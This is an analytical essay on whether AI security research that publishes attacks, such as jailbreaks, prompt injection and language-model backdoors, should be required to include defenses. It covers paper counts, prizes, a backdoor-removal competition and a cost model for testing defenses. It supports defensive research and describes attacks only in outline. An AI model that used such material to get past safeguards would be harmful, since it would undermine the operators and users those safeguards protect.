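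Few threat models for chatbots are nearly as exact as NIST's rules for one special use of a hash function, which it corrected in August 2008. In the attack described in NIST's *Federal Register Notices*, the attacker first chooses a message of at most 2^*k* bits and only then learns a random value. Against that attack, a function with *n*-bit digests must provide *n* − *k* bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2^(*n*−*k*) steps.

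In the meantime, users could also switch to the SHA-2 family, which was already a standard. NIST saw no specific reason to expect a practical attack on SHA-2 soon, but it still wanted another option. This was partly because it considered the designs of SHA-1 and SHA-2 similar, so a method that worked on one might eventually help against the other.

### Does this apply to AI?

These cases are a reason not to require a working defense from everyone who finds a flaw, but AI differs from hardware and cryptography in ways that affect the argument.

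Proposed defenses are easier to judge in cryptography and hardware security than in AI, because cryptographers can define a break exactly and hardware researchers can count flipped bits. A reviewer who doubts PARA can put a different *N* into the formula, but there is no such formula for checking the doctoral students' email filter. The strong forms of the requirement would therefore work worse for most attacks on AI models than in these two fields, which have managed without them.

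Some parts of an AI system are closer to hardware. It would be more reasonable to ask for a defense in a paper on an attack with a fix that reviewers can test, such as the email assistant's confirmation step, than in a paper on jailbreaks.

AI companies can also act faster than chip makers. A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for all users at once, but nobody can redesign memory already inside millions of computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had mitigations for Boundary Point Jailbreaking by the time it became public. Except for open-weight models, this speed favors a notification rule, because a few weeks' warning may achieve more in AI than several months do in hardware.

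Supporters of a stronger requirement can point out that AI has no equivalent of SHA-2, which users could move to when Wang's team weakened SHA-1. An operator who reads about a new prompt injection can't switch to a model known to resist all such attacks, and no standards body is about to choose one. If nobody else has the job of producing a replacement, perhaps the people who find the flaw should at least try.

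Replacing a hash function took seven years and a competition with 64 entries, even though the requirements fit in a government notice. A few students can't make up for the lack of such a process by adding a short defense section to an attack paper. It would make more sense to fund the process separately, and the people running it could use attack papers to decide what to test.

The strongest reason for more caution in AI is that many attacks are easy to copy. To use Rowhammer, an attacker has to understand a particular kind of memory and run a program on the target machine, but anyone who can read English can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot. The lack of confirmed Rowhammer attacks therefore doesn't show that publishing jailbreaks is safe. The ease of copying jailbreaks is a good reason to leave working prompts out of a paper, or to delay publication until the company has responded.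 Requiring a defense would reduce this risk less, because the prompts would still work on every system whose operator had not installed the defense.

Rowhammer, Spectre and SHA-1 are also famous partly because publishing the attacks turned out fairly well. These three cases can't show how often publishing without a fix does more good than harm, because a less well-known attack that criminals copied from a paper would set a different precedent. Like the optional checksums, PARA shows that a good defense in the original paper may change little by itself.

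## The 2026 case for rewarding defense research

Conferences and funders could reward people who choose to work on defense instead of requiring defenses from people who study attacks. Zhang argued for this in May 2026, saying that researchers publish more attacks on AI systems than defenses, partly because attacks are easier to publish. Zhang does not call for a defense requirement or any other specific measure, and leaves open how to design good incentives. But someone who accepts the argument could easily see a requirement as the obvious remedy.

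### What Zhang counted

Zhang labeled the works cited in 16 systematization papers, which are reviews that organize the research on a subject, by main contribution. After removing duplicates and anything that was neither an attack nor a defense, such as datasets and surveys, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also counted the papers cited in 21 surveys. Among the 15 with a usable ratio, the mean was 2.15 attack papers per defense paper.

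The imbalance was much larger at security conferences and journals than at AI ones. Among the papers cited in the 16 reviews, security venues had published 189 attacks and 90 defenses (2.10 to 1), while AI venues had published 332 attacks and 297 defenses (1.12 to 1). At USENIX Security the ratio was 3.5 to 1. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defenses than attacks, but computer vision conferences had far more attacks than defenses.

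Zhang suggests that reviewers at security venues may favor attack papers, but researchers may instead be submitting those papers where other attack researchers will read them. Nobody can tell which from published papers alone, because they don't show how many submissions were rejected.

### Problems with the count

The 16 reviews show what their authors chose to cite, which is different from what the field produced. A review of attacks naturally cites attacks. One review, on attacks by people who can't see inside the model, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another, on certified defenses, cites 19 and 162. The totals in Zhang's appendix, before the removal of duplicates, change a lot without these two:

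| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified defenses | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

A single review can therefore move the result from near parity to almost two to one. The median is steadier, at about 1.8 attack papers cited per defense paper for both reviews and surveys. So a few extreme cases don't fully explain the imbalance, though it still depends on which subjects people chose to review.

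The surveys' mean of 2.15 attacks per defense is too high because averaging ratios gives too much weight to surveys that cite more attacks. If one survey cites five attacks per defense and another cites five defenses per attack, their ratios are 5 and 0.2, and the mean is 2.6 even though the two are equally lopsided. Together, the 15 surveys cite 627 attacks and 374 defenses, or 1.68 to 1. The appendix also lists a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers but gives no ratio for it. Including that survey would lower the mean to 2.03.

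Two other studies counted conference papers. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 72% of the security conference papers they reviewed focused on attacks, which supports Zhang's figure for security venues. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covered more than 400 papers from three years of leading vision and machine learning conferences. About 74% of the machine learning conference papers dealt with defenses, compared with 40% of the vision conference papers. So there is decent evidence that attacks dominated at security conferences, but defenses were already well ahead at machine learning conferences. Both counts predate ChatGPT, so neither covers the boom in jailbreak papers.

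The studies that retested published defenses count as attack papers under Zhang's labels, so a conference that encouraged more of them would worsen its ratio while giving operators better information. Zhang also counts tools that protect people from facial recognition, such as Fawkes, as attacks. Because each paper gets only one label, an attack paper that adds a defense is still an attack paper, so a defense requirement could produce many new defenses without changing Zhang's ratio.

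### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Whenever a new AI model appears, researchers can test a known attack on it and write another paper. Zhang cites a review of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a model's training data included a particular example. The review described a surge of membership inference papers, many with weak evaluations, after the GPT models appeared.

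A defense has to work in a wide range of settings, whereas an attack can be impressive even if it works only in a favorable one. For example, some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates that a device sends while helping to train a model, and they often work best when each update comes from a single example. Defenses can also interfere with each other, since making a model harder to fool can make its training data less private.

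Reputation may matter too. Researchers tend to see a defense as temporary, but they may go on admiring an attack after someone has fixed the flaw. Companies also often keep their defenses secret. One of the reviews found no industry defenses against several kinds of model theft, which could mean that companies had none or that they hadn't disclosed them. To the extent that companies had undisclosed defenses, the shortage of published defenses overstates the shortage of protection.

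A defense requirement would address very little of this. It wouldn't make defenses easier to test, stop them from interfering with each other or persuade companies to publish theirs. It would get more defenses published, mainly because reviewers would accept papers for the attacks in them. That would help with Zhang's complaint that reviewers hold defenses to a stricter standard, but only by getting defenses published that reviewers might reject if they were submitted alone.

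### Two objections to more defense research

Zhang responds to the objection that researchers should map the threats first by arguing that they have been mapping some of them for years, including adversarial examples and membership inference. The gap between attack and defense research also widened between 2017 and 2022, when it should have narrowed if attacks dominated only because the field was young.

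The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second is weaker. Zhang measured the gap as a difference between two numbers, which grows whenever a field grows. If researchers publish 20 attacks and 10 defenses one year and 200 and 100 a few years later, the gap grows from 10 to 100 but the ratio stays the same. Zhang also warns that the gap's apparent narrowing after 2022 is probably due to the time it takes for new papers to appear in reviews.

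The other objection is that good defenses exist but organizations don't use them because they are slow, expensive or hard to install. The optional checksums for image datasets are an example. Zhang partly agrees, and asks for more than papers, including realistic testing and better ways to turn research into working products. But Zhang also argues that other people can't examine or build on defenses that exist only as private engineering practice.

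This second objection applies at least as strongly to a defense requirement. If the bottleneck is installing defenses, many more proposals from people who don't run the affected systems won't help much.

### Prizes

The Internet Defense Prize is an early attempt to reward defense directly. Facebook, now Meta, created it with USENIX in 2014. Facebook (2016) said that the industry had a history of "over-rotating toward offensive work" that did little for most people. The prize money rose from $50,000 in the first year to $200,000 by 2018, according to Facebook (2018).

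Some of the winners were defenses, as the prize's name suggests. The 2017 prize went to a way of detecting targeted phishing emails, and Hooimeijer (2019) announced a winner that isolates sensitive data inside a program. But in 2020 the first prize went to an 11-month study of robocalls, and USENIX (2021) announced three winners that were all about attacks or vulnerabilities, including a paper by Carlini on poisoning training data. Defenses were still winning in 2022, when a method for safely running untrusted software tied for second prize, according to Security Boulevard.

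The 2026 winner exposed a way for Android apps to link people's web browsing to their identities without their knowledge. IMDEA Networks (2026), which co-led the research, reports that major browsers and Android added mitigations after the team disclosed the problem. Three institutions shared the $25,000 award.

USENIX still says winners will provide a working prototype, particularly for "prevention and defense". Yet the judges have repeatedly chosen attack research, presumably because they thought it made the internet safer. If a prize created to correct an excess of attacks can reasonably go to attacks, it seems harsh to require every attack paper to contain a defense. In the 2026 case, the companies that made the browsers and the operating system were also much better placed than the researchers to fix them.

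It is hard to say whether the prize has led anyone to work on defense. It rewards a handful of papers a year, and the winners might have done the same research anyway. When a paper is presented at a conference, it may also be too early to judge a defense, because outsiders have had little chance to attack it. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper on a method meant to protect the privacy of training data. Carlini and others then argued that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. A prize for defenses that remain unbroken after three years would partly avoid this problem, though doctoral students might not want to wait that long for credit.

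### A competition for defenses

Competitions let organizers test every defense the same way. The Anti-Backdoor Challenge at IEEE SaTML 2026 gave teams language models with hidden backdoors, each planted by a "distinct and undisclosed method". The teams had to remove the bad behavior without seeing the training data or a clean copy of the model. In the final phase, they had 24 hours on one graphics processor, which ruled out defenses that only a large company could afford.

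There were six tasks, and the score combined ordinary performance with resistance to the backdoor. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) published these results in February:

| Entry | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Winning team | 90.98 |
| Model trained without a backdoor | 87.45 |
| Organizers' simple defense | 81.15 |

Six of the nine teams in the final phase beat the simple defense, which averages several compromised models. The winner also beat the model that never had a backdoor, probably because ordinary performance counts toward the score. The winner's advantage over the simple defense came mostly from the classification tasks and the harder of the two multilingual tasks. It did very slightly worse than the simple defense on both text generation tasks.

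This is more useful than nine separate papers would have been, because each team could then have chosen a test that suited its own method. The top three teams also had to submit their code and a report. But the organizers supplied the compromised models, and nobody planted a new backdoor designed to survive the winning defense. That matters less for backdoors than for jailbreaks, because a poisoner has to act before the defender does. Still, the next poisoner can read the winners' reports. The organizers could add a second round in which other teams get the winning code and try to beat it.

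Competitions also need a problem that someone can score, so they suit backdoors in a fixed set of models better than flaws in one company's email assistant. The doctoral students couldn't easily enter their filter in a contest, although someone could organize one for such filters.

### Funding and credit for retesting

Unlike prizes, which reward finished work, grants can pay for work that may fail. In 2018, Facebook gave $800,000 in grants for internet security research, four times that year's prize. For AI, a funder could pay people to test defenses or maintain the defenses' code, since this work is unlikely to win a prize.

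Researchers currently have little reason to test somebody else's defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that breaking one defense usually doesn't count as a research contribution. People who want to publish a break therefore tend to collect eight or ten defenses that fail in interesting ways. This is efficient for them, but operators who use the first defense broken have to wait until the others are broken to learn that theirs fails, and a defense that fails for a boring reason may never be included.

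Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want machine learning conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for work that challenges published papers. The researchers being criticized would take part in the review. Critics now often use blogs and social media, where nobody checks their claims and few later researchers find them. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who found that a new training method had looked good only because its competitor was badly tuned. The researcher never wrote this up because they believed the field would not value it. IEEE S&P's public meta-reviews help a little by recording reviewers' doubts, but they come out before most outside testing.

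Conferences have moved in both directions on replication studies. For 2026, NeurIPS made a long-running reproducibility challenge an official track for the first time, although a journal has to accept the papers first and they don't appear in the main proceedings. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) invited studies that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", but the 2027 call lists "No Replication submissions" among its main changes. Researchers can presumably still submit an attack on a published defense as an ordinary paper, if they can persuade reviewers it is new enough.

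USENIX Security also gives badges to papers whose code and data pass certain checks. A tally titled *USENIX Security* shows that evaluators reproduced the results of 150 papers in 2025. The badges are valuable, but they show only that repeating an experiment gives the same result. The Sabre paper might have earned one, because its experiment was repeatable even though it was wrong.

Rewarding retests would improve attack papers too. Zhang cites a review that found some attacks on shared training updates were weaker than earlier papers had suggested. A company that reads only the earlier papers could waste money defending against those attacks.

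### A hundred add-on defenses

A rough calculation can show what a requirement would need in order to work. The numbers below are illustrative, not a forecast for any conference.

Suppose conferences accept 100 attack papers a year, and a new rule makes each one include a defense. Let *s* be the share of these defenses that really work, and *t* the share that independent experts test properly. Assume that a proper test always exposes a bad defense, and that operators are willing to use any defense nobody has broken. Then:

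- Working defenses available: 100 × *s*
- Broken defenses that still look good: 100 × (1 − *t*) × (1 − *s*)

The retests of published defenses support starting with a low value for *s*, though the true rate may be higher. The table uses 10% and a much more generous 50%.

A *t* of 10% would already be an improvement. Carlini and Rando's team found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose defenses against adversarial examples, and noted that later studies had broken over thirty published defenses. That is about 2%, but the 1,652 papers include some that aren't about defenses, and the count of broken defenses leaves out any that were tested and survived.

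The 2020 retest of thirteen image defenses took four researchers two months, or about 0.6 person-months per defense if they worked full time.

| Scenario | Tested | Really work | Working defenses | Broken ones that look good | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defenses, little testing | 10% | 10% | 10 | 81 | 6 person-months |
| Weak defenses, thorough testing | 90% | 10% | 10 | 9 | 55 person-months |
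| Good defenses, little testing | 10% | 50% | 50 | 45 | 6 person-months |
| Good defenses, thorough testing | 90% | 50% | 50 | 5 | 55 person-months |

In the last row, the favorable scenario, operators could choose from 55 defenses and be right about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in nine in the first row.

Suppose also that relying on a broken defense does as much harm as using a working one does good. The rule then breaks even when

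*t* = 1 − *s*/(1 − *s*)

If half the defenses work, the rule breaks even with no testing. If 30% work, experts need to test 57 of the 100 for it to break even, and if 10% work, they need to test 89. So unless add-on defenses are far better than those in the retests, the share that experts test determines whether the rule helps. It is also the number conferences can change most, because they can pay for testing but can't make a hard problem easier.

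If operators were more cautious and used only defenses that had passed a proper test, the broken ones would do no harm, but the result would still depend on testing. In the first row, a hundred teams' work would then yield one defense they were willing to use, compared with 45 in the favorable scenario.

Designing defenses also takes authors' time. If each defense takes one person-month, the favorable scenario requires 155 person-months, or about three for each working defense, which would be little work for the result. The first scenario requires 106 person-months and produces ten working defenses that nobody can tell apart from 81 broken ones.

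Testing could easily take more or less work than assumed. In a contest described by Apruzzese and colleagues, one person took 12 days to get a set of fraudulent web pages past a detector, while the winning team of two took 42 days because it was trying to use as few attempts as possible. Old code can also be hard to run. Carlini and Rando's team selected 211 distinct image defenses with public code but got only 46 of them running, usually giving up on the others after a few hours. Requiring authors to supply working code would reduce the work needed for every later test.

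AI could lower the cost much further. Carlini and Rando's team built an agent that attacked defenses for $0.51 to $3.74 each, depending on the model. With the best model, it broke 11 of 51 real implementations. If a tester caught only a fifth of bad defenses, testing all 100 in the weak scenario would still leave 72 broken ones that seemed to work, and passing the test might make people trust them more. But that was in March 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. An agent that could reliably do what those four researchers did in 2020 would make thorough testing affordable and considerably strengthen the case for a requirement.

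Even then, conferences could do the same testing without the rule, since they already receive plenty of defenses. Fifty-five person-months would be enough to test 90 of them, and their designers at least chose to work on defense. The requirement would be better only if attack researchers' defenses are unusually good or address flaws that nobody else is working on.

### More defenses without more protection

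Suppose that before the rule, conferences published 100 attack papers and 50 defense papers a year. If every attack paper also had to propose a defense, the number of proposed defenses would rise to 150, and anyone counting them would conclude that the shortage was over. In the first scenario, only ten of the 100 added defenses would work.

Many of the new defenses would probably also resemble each other. Carlini and Rando's team left most variants of adversarial training out of their collection because dozens of them differed only in ways that didn't matter to an attacker. Authors in a hurry would have good reason to produce more near-duplicates. If thirty papers on prompt injection each proposed a small classifier trained to spot suspicious text, an operator would gain little more from all thirty than from one, and a new attack might well get past them all.

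The rule could also take time away from better work. The three doctoral students would have to spend a month on their email filter when they could be attacking the filters that companies already use, or helping the two vendors reproduce the flaw. Either would do more for people who use the assistants, even though it wouldn't add to the number of defenses.
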